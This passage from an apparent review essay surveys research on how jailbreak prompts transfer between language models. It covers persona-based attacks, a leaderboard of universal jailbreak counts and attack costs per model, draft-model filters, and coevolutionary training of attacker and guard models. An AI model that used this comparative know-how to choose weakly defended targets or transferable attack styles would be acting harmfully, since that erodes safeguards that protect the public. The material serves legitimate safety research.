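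Vicuna had a similar history, because LMSYS trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT. That may be one reason why prompts written for ChatGPT raised the success rate on illegal-activity questions as much for Vicuna as for GPT-3.5. Attacks also transferred well in the opposite direction. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated attack developed on Vicuna and another open model, which succeeded over 85 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45 per cent on GPT-4 and an early Claude. GPT-3.5 may have been the easiest of the three to jailbreak, so this only weakly supports the similarity explanation.

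Transfer also depends on the type of jailbreak. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026), a later version of the same study, reports that prompts giving the model a persona transfer far more often than prompts disguising the request in a cipher. Nearly all the prompts on JailbreakChat used some kind of pretending, mostly because it is easy to write. Amateurs may therefore have created transferable prompts without trying to.

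### When transfer fails

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks between Vision-Language Models*, studied jailbreaks made of images instead of text. They used automated methods to develop these images against models that accept both images and text, and tested them on more than 40 such models. They found it extremely difficult to make an image that worked on models it had not been developed on.

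*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that such failures depend on where an attack acts. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still represent the inputs differently inside, so there is no reason to expect an attack on one model's internal representations to work on another. In the paper's experiments, such attacks jailbroke the models they targeted but failed to transfer. Attacks on the input, which all models share, could transfer, including some that used images. Schaeffer and colleagues' failures to transfer image jailbreaks may therefore partly reflect their method. Forum prompts are all attacks on the input, since chatbot users can't reach anything else.

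Jailbreaks that act on the input do not always transfer between models either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, compares methods by developing prompts on one model and trying them on others. The method that transferred best succeeded about 43 per cent of the time on average. It relied on language models' tendency to continue a text in the way it began, which they all share because of how they are trained.

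Cai and colleagues used three automated methods to write jailbreaks for models with up to 72 billion parameters, then tested whether they transferred to six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. The transfer rate varied greatly with the method and the small model. But even jailbreaks that usually failed on a small model often produced an occasional unsafe answer, while ordinary harmless prompts almost never did.

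They used this difference to build a filter. A small model drafts 20 answers to each prompt, a checking program reads them, and the filter blocks the prompt if more than 15 per cent are unsafe. The better of two versions missed fewer jailbreaks than the same checking program did when it read only the prompt. The average reduction was 32 percentage points, but it was 57 for one attack method and under 8 for another. The filter also accepted 98 per cent of harmless prompts, but these were ordinary tasks such as writing and reasoning, and it might block harmless role-play stories more often.

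If developers adopted filters like this, they would reverse the expected effect of patching. The more models a jailbreak works on, the more likely it is to work on the small model and be detected. A prompt that works only on the large model would pass the filter, so this kind of patch would favour specialist jailbreaks.

### Models that differ only by chance

Chang and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks transfer between models that nobody has tried to make different. They took three models trained from scratch on each of 25 collections of text, each with a different random starting point and order of examples. They then gave all 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. They ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and compared how often each prompt got past each pair of models.

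| What the two models share | Correlation between their weaknesses | Success of one model's weakest-point prompts on the other, relative to the first | Share of one model's most reliable jailbreaks that are as reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same initial training run | 0.984 | 99% | 75% |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93% | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% | 59% |

The third column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model. The last column covers prompts that worked at least 90% of the time.

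Chang and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first row and the others. Training again on the same text produces a model with noticeably different weaknesses, almost as different as if the text had changed too. Of the 91 jailbreak wrappers they compared, the best one on a given model was also the best on a second model in 67 per cent of comparisons when both models came from the same initial run, but in only 27 per cent when they came from separate runs on the same text.

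The bottom row matters at least as much for transfer. Two models trained on different text still broke on mostly the same prompts, although nobody had ever written a jailbreak for either. The best prompts for one worked 92 per cent as often on the other. Some wrappers are stronger than others on all these models, and some questions are easier to get answered.

The models shared their architecture and safety training, which would make them more alike than products from rival companies. They are also very small by current standards. The judging program missed many refusals, and correcting its results against human labels lowered the average success rate from 0.528 to 0.278. But when two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand, models from the same initial run still agreed more closely than models from separate runs.

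The case in the first row resembles a uniform host population. If many companies build products on one base model (a model after its initial training), their products may share nearly all its weaknesses, and a jailbreak for one would spread easily to the rest. But Chang and colleagues changed only the order of examples in the safety training, so products fine-tuned for different purposes would probably differ more than their models did.

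The experiment also supports the idea that a new release can break or revive jailbreaks by accident, since a new initial training run was enough to change a model's weaknesses.

### The leading models in July 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, which measured how many ways there are to jailbreak each and the cost of finding one. The researchers built the attacks from 67 components, such as a persona or an appeal to a false authority, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. One experienced tester chose 500 expert combinations. The tests used 72 requests on each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

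| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tries combinations one by one. The attacker tests each on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on about 100 requests to check that it is reliable. About one combination in 16 succeeded on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the cost is the number of attempts multiplied by the price of each. The team then added a correction for successes that were near-copies of one another, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

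The lower limit of $14,200 also applies to biological requests on Grok and Gemini, where random search found nothing. Requests on other subjects cost $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini.

Timm and colleagues do not report how many combinations worked on both Grok and Gemini, but the number must be at least 116, because 385 of the tester's 500 combinations worked on Grok and 231 worked on Gemini (385 + 231 − 500). That minimum is half of those that worked on Gemini, though the subjects may have differed. The tester had not designed the combinations for any particular model, and none worked on all four models.

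FAR.AI used these results to define a Minimal Standard for safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy defences that stop every known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably getting dangerous answers in the five subjects. A model that fails the standard lacks defences that its competitors already use, but passing does not show that a model is secure.

The test's largest omission is adaptive attacks, in which a program keeps changing a prompt according to how the model responds. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models but would cost too much to run on every combination. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to fixed prompts. The cost estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than as actual prices.

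The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the judging programs missed 23.6 per cent of the jailbreaks that human labellers marked as successful. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 90 per cent of requests would appear to work on about 69 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the zeros, though. When people checked 200 random attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models, they found no successful jailbreaks.

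The full results also include some earlier model versions, which allow a limited comparison over time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Among the tester's combinations, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 was no stronger than Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects. If a patch was responsible, it protected only biology, and the same kinds of prompt still worked in other subjects.

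### Selection or resemblance?

Prompts might transfer because users move between models and keep the ones that work everywhere. Transferability would then be an adaptation, like a generalist parasite's ability to infect several hosts. Or prompts might transfer because models resemble one another, so a prompt written for one will often work on others whether or not anyone tries it there.

Resemblance explains the 2023 results better. About 90 per cent of FlowGPT's jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. If people had used models in those proportions and tried prompts on models at random, a generalist prompt would have needed at least 90 per cent of a specialist's success rate on GPT-3.5 to spread as fast. Even that overstates the generalist's chances, because people chose prompts for the model they had and so had little reason to prefer one that also worked on PaLM2.

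The dates support the same conclusion, because ten of the 11 largest families began before Google released PaLM2 in June 2023, so their founders cannot have written for it. Later members of those families could have adapted to it, and Shen and colleagues' averages do not separate early members from late ones. Chang and colleagues' small models provide clearer evidence, because many of the same jailbreaks worked on them even though users had never encountered them.

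Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks moved between models. The busiest account in Shen and colleagues' data adapted its jailbreaks to newer models, and about 7 per cent of FlowGPT's jailbreaks were for models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including several based on Meta's LLaMA. But a user who rewrites a prompt for each new model makes a series of specialised prompts, and this does not favour a single prompt that works on all of them.

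Moving between models can reduce the need for transferable prompts. Timm and colleagues worry that people refused by one model will look for another that helps. Someone who gets nothing from Claude Fable 5 can switch to Grok 4.5 and find a jailbreak there much more easily than one that works on both.

Selection could also favour transferable jailbreaks indirectly. Angell and colleagues found that the stronger a jailbreak is on one model, the more likely it is to work on a similar one. Users who copy the strongest prompts for GPT-3.5 would therefore tend to spread prompts that transfer, even if they never try them on another model. Similarly, when breeders select animals for one trait, another can change with it.

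Patching could strengthen or weaken this effect, depending on what the safeguard detects. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of famous prompts to work less well because developers patch them, while the underlying technique still transfers in new wording. This is an assumption of their test, so it does not count as evidence. If they are right, patches that target wording favour techniques that can be reworded, which may also be the ones that work on many models. But such patches also affect the most widely copied prompts most, including any that people copied because they were strong.

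The best way to decide between the two explanations is to compare how well early and late members of a family transfer, adjusting for their success on the original model. After this adjustment, early and late members should transfer equally well if prompts transfer only because models are alike. If users have been selecting for transfer, later members should transfer better.

Shen and colleagues ran the earliest and latest prompts of each large family on six models, which provides some of the data needed. Suppose an early prompt raises success by 40 points on GPT-3.5 and by an average of 20 points on the other models, so that half of its effect transfers. If a late prompt from the same family gains 50 points on GPT-3.5 and 25 on the other models, it is stronger but no more transferable. If it gains 50 and 40, four fifths of its effect transfers. The comparison should use only subjects that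 the models usually refuse, because jailbreaks can lower success on other subjects.

Late prompts could seem more transferable than early ones merely because other developers have had less time to include them in safety training. Testing the prompts on a model whose training ended before the first DAN prompts appeared would remove this problem.

The test should also include models that users of these prompts rarely or never tried. If late prompts do better on these models as well, they have become more general. If they do better only on the models people were switching to, they have adapted to those particular models.

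Linking any improvement to patching would require more recent prompts. Shen and colleagues' collection ends only weeks after the November 2023 snapshot, so it contains few prompts that anyone could have written or chosen in response to it.

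## What happens when attackers and defenders are made to coevolve in experiments?

In an experiment, researchers can save every generation of attackers and defenders and later test any attacker against any defender, as biologists do with frozen bacteria and phages. This is harder with jailbreaks used in the real world, because forum archives hold only the prompts that people happened to post and developers eventually switch off old models. Researchers can also run an experiment many times from different starting points. The contest over ChatGPT happened only once, so nobody can say whether DAN would become famous again if it were repeated.

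### Programs that fight one another

The experiment that follows the Red Queen idea most directly uses the 1984 computer game Core War rather than jailbreaks. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for the game. The programs share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns running one instruction each. They can overwrite one another's code, and the goal is to make opponents crash. A battle of N programs is worth N points, spread evenly over the running time and split at each moment among the programs still running. If one of two programs crashes a quarter of the way through, it gets 0.25 points and the survivor gets 1.75.

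Each run starts with one human-written program. In the first round, the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and repeatedly edits new programs, while a search procedure keeps those that do best against the starting program. In the second round, the search looks for a program that does best in a battle with both the starting program and the first winner. By the tenth round, a new program faces ten earlier ones, which no longer change. Within each round, the search groups candidates by behaviour, such as how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group. When Kumar and colleagues removed this grouping, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

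For comparison, the first experiment ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of them. The average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

They then made 96 runs of many rounds each and tested the winners against 317 human-written programs that had not been used in the search. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these programs. One program from these runs beat 80 per cent of the human-written programs outright. The winners became more general even though each round rewarded success only against a handful of earlier opponents.

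Winners from separate runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues compared the winners' scores against all the human-written programs, and these scores differed less between runs as the rounds went on. The tendency was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs, and they estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The code itself did not converge. If jailbreaks behave similarly, users in separate communities may arrive at the same trick in different words.

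To look for cycles, the team counted sets of three winners in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. There were 77 per cent fewer of these sets in runs where each new program faced up to ten earlier winners than in runs where it faced only the most recent one. But the winners became more general in both kinds of run, so cycles and overall progress can happen together.

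Core War has no hosts or parasites, since every program both attacks and defends itself. It is closer to Van Valen's competing species than to a model and its jailbreaks. A program also faces no penalty like over-refusal for being too defensive.

### Why old weaknesses come back

A program that has to beat only the last winner can win with a strategy that an earlier program would have defeated. If paper has just won, scissors beats it, then rock beats scissors, and then paper beats rock. When earlier winners stay in the contest, paper cannot return so easily, because it has to face scissors too.

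Trained defenders have the same problem for a further reason. Training adjusts the same weights that hold the older defences, and if no old attack appears in the training data, the defender loses nothing in its score when it forgets how to stop one. Suppose attackers have used tactics A, B and C in turn, and two defences block these shares of the attacks:

| Defence (invented) | Tactic A | Tactic B | Tactic C | Success of attackers using C | Success of attackers free to choose |
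|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mostly on the latest attacker | 30% | 60% | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| Trained on all three | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

A developer who tests only against the latest attacker will prefer the first defence, even though an attacker who remembers tactic A gets past it 70 per cent of the time.

If a defender trains equally against every earlier opponent, it responds less and less to new threats, because the newest opponent makes up half of the training in the second round but only a tenth in the tenth. Kumar and colleagues expected their programs to change more slowly in later rounds partly for this reason.

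Another approach is to keep several different opponents at once. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose doing this for jailbreaks with a method from military wargame simulations. Every attacker would face every defender, and each would be ranked on its results against the whole opposing population, so that none could win by exploiting a single opponent. The two sides would take turns evolving, each while the other stayed fixed. This is a position paper with no experiments, so it offers no evidence about unseen attacks or over-refusal.

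Raj and Deb's most useful suggestion is to score over-refusal separately instead of including it in one total. Suppose guard X blocks 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests, guard Y blocks 90 and refuses 1, and guard Z blocks 88 and refuses 2. The method would drop Z, because Y is better on both counts, and keep X and Y for a person to choose between. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. With 50 attackers and 50 defenders, each generation needs 2,500 matches, and a language model must respond in every match. Raj and Deb also say it is unknown whether taking turns still works when many populations change on different schedules.

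### One model in both roles

The first study to train attacker and defender together in this way used a single model for both. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the model first receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to be harder to judge. It then answers its own rewritten version, without access to the reasoning behind it. A separate classifier scores the exchange, and training adjusts the model in both roles after each batch. If the two parts of the defender's score are worth one point each, the outcomes are:

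| Request | Defender's response | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything averages only one point if half the requests are harmless, whereas one that can tell harmless requests from harmful ones averages two. The attacker receives the opposite of the defender's score, so it also gains when the defender refuses a harmless request that the attacker has disguised. This puts direct pressure on the defender not to over-refuse.

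Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game, in which a flat refusal scores zero and unsafe answers score less. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. The attacker would switch to any prompt that gave the defender a below-average score, so no prompt can lead to a score below zero. The defender is then safe against every possible prompt, but only as the scoring model judges safety and only if training reaches equilibrium, which they concede is hard in practice.

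Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 14 sets of safety questions. For models that already had safety training, the share of successful attacks fell by up to 95 per cent in relative terms (for example, from 20 per cent to 1 per cent). Models trained on a fixed collection of attacks were considerably less robust. The researchers report that models trained only on the game between attacker and defender rarely refused harmless requests, but that this training could make their ordinary conversation worse, so they added general training examples.

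Training against a changing defender also made the attacks 17.8 per cent more varied than training against a fixed one, which led the attacker to settle on a few themes. Other experiments suggest that a changing defender does not always keep attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained separate attacking and defending models in alternation, rewarding the defender for detailed help with harmless requests. Their defenders were about as safe as those from earlier methods on tests that included the DAN prompts Shen and colleagues had collected from forums. But the variety of the attacks collapsed during training, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the collapse may leave the defender weaker against kinds of attack it was not trained on.

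*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also uses two separate models. Its defender learns to answer harmful requests with safe information on a related subject. Such an answer would score worse than a refusal under Liu, Jiang and colleagues' scoring system.

### Populations of attackers and guards

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained four attackers and four defenders at a time. They mainly studied finding security flaws in program code, but they also applied the method to jailbreaks. Each defender was a guard, a filter that estimates the probability that a prompt should be blocked. The attackers reworded harmful requests. An attacker scored only if the protected model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a harmful answer, and it scored higher when the guards' estimates were lower. The guards scored for blocking the attackers' prompts and letting harmless ones through,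 with an extra penalty for blocking harmless ones.

The method tested attackers in pairs against the same request and the same guards, and credited each attacker with its own score minus the other's. If two attackers score 0.1 and 0.3 on a hard request, their credits are −0.2 and +0.2. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 on an easy request produce the same credits, so getting an easy request is no advantage. Every 50 rounds the method replaced the weakest member of each population with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. Variety also counted towards survival, which helped to stop all the members from adopting the same tactic.

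Pahwa and colleagues then tested one guard from each training method on 1,725 prompts not used in training. A different model from the one used in training judged the answers. They measured over-refusal on 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Guard | Test prompts that led to harmful answers | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Trained on a fixed collection | 9.2% | 3.5% |
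| One attacker and one guard | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Four separately trained pairs, guards voting | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Populations, ordinary credit | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Populations, credit relative to a peer | 4.6% | 3.8% |

A single coevolving pair did only one point better than ordinary training, and most of the improvement came from having several pairs. About half of the test prompts were harmless, so the rates among harmful prompts are roughly twice the overall rates, at 72.0 per cent without a guard and 9.2 per cent with the best one. The best guard increased over-refusal only slightly, adding about four refusals in 250 safe prompts to the 2.1 per cent that the protected model refused by itself.

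Pahwa and colleagues also matched attackers and guards from different stages of training, which amounts to a time-shift test. The figures are the percentages of the attackers' own prompts that passed the guard and got a harmful answer:

| | Attackers a quarter of the way through | Attackers halfway | Final attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard a quarter of the way through | not reported | not reported | 38.2 |
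| Guard halfway | not reported | not reported | 31.5 |
| Final guard | 5.1 | 6.4 | 9.3 |

Later attackers did better against the same guard, and later guards did better against the same attackers, as in an arms race. The final guard was strongest against the oldest attackers, so it had not forgotten their tactics. This test covers only the guard from the full population, so it does not show whether a guard trained in a single pair would have forgotten. A guard trained against attackers that never changed let through 18.6 per cent of the final attackers' prompts, twice as many as the coevolved guard did.

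The code-security contest is a clear example of the Red Queen effect. The attackers' success rose from 19 to 37 per cent against a fixed early defender, but stayed near 14 per cent against the current defender because the defenders were improving too. When Pahwa and colleagues stopped replacing weak members and rewarding variety, the attackers used fewer of the six kinds of disguise, and the share of runs that collapsed into a trivial strategy or a single tactic rose from one in 12 to five in 12.

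A simpler safeguard against forgetting is to keep every successful attack and retrain on the whole archive. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, did this for three generations with models that accept images and text, mixing the attacks with a much larger number of harmless conversations. On kinds of attack left out of training, the success rate fell from 20.9 per cent to 2.5 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent after training on a fixed collection. Neither method caused any refusals of safe requests. But the percentages suggest that each test used fewer than 80 attacks, with about two succeeding against the archive method and six against the fixed collection. If the two methods were equally effective, the archive method would still have two or fewer of those eight successes about one time in seven.

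### A contest without retraining

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, built a platform that can test any attacker against any defence on a shared model. No model's weights change. After each round, the platform gives both sides suggestions based on what has happened so far, which they can use or ignore. The protected model holds invented secrets, such as account numbers, so a judge can check whether an answer reveals one of these secrets or something the model made up. The platform also runs blocked prompts through the model without delivering the answers, to check whether the attacks would have worked.

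In the main test, one attacker played 30 rounds against each defence. With the weakest defence, no attacks succeeded against one protected model, but 70 per cent succeeded against another, the smallest of the four models. Since the defence was the same, the difference came from the models' own training. In another run, no attacks succeeded against a model with a minimal defence, but the model itself had refused all 30 and the defence had blocked none. Three runs of one pairing gave attack success rates of 20, 0 and 20 per cent, so a single 30-round battle is weak evidence.

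Shen, Toyoda and Leung scored defences on the attacks they stopped and did not report how often they refused harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. Their attacker wrote new prompts during the contest, but they did not reserve any kinds of attack for testing the defences afterwards. They also say that the platform leaves out transfer between models. The results are more useful for judging how to score a contest than for deciding whether attackers and defenders coevolved.

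### How the experiments differ from online forums

Researchers give both sides a fixed budget and regular turns. In Pahwa and colleagues' code contest, each side received 500 updates. Forum users, by contrast, could adapt far more often than OpenAI released new snapshots. The contest's steady 14 per cent success rate is probably due in part to the equal schedule, and success rates would change more if one side could adapt many times before the other responded.

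The attackers in these experiments also learn from a precise score. Pahwa and colleagues told their attackers how strongly the guards had suspected each prompt, because under pass/fail scoring, two attackers that both failed would get the same score and learn nothing from it. A person on Reddit usually sees only a refusal. Detailed scores should let attackers adapt faster than forum users can, though they may also lead attackers to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the defender's.

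In these experiments, a program removes the lowest-scoring members of a population and reproduces the others, so an attack can't spread because it is funny, and a strong one can't disappear because few people saw it. Both happened in 2023. Coevolution should therefore look faster and more regular here than on forums. But the attackers can't bring in ideas from elsewhere, as people can. The "unseen" attacks in these studies are mostly ones left out of the training data. They are a weaker test than new attacks invented by experts, such as the testers who got past Anthropic's two-stage filter.

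Most of the defenders were small, at 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Pahwa and colleagues did not try populations larger than four. Kumar and colleagues saw no significant gain from larger models in Core War, but there the model only wrote the programs and did not have to remember any defences. A much larger defender might forget less because it has room for more defences at once.
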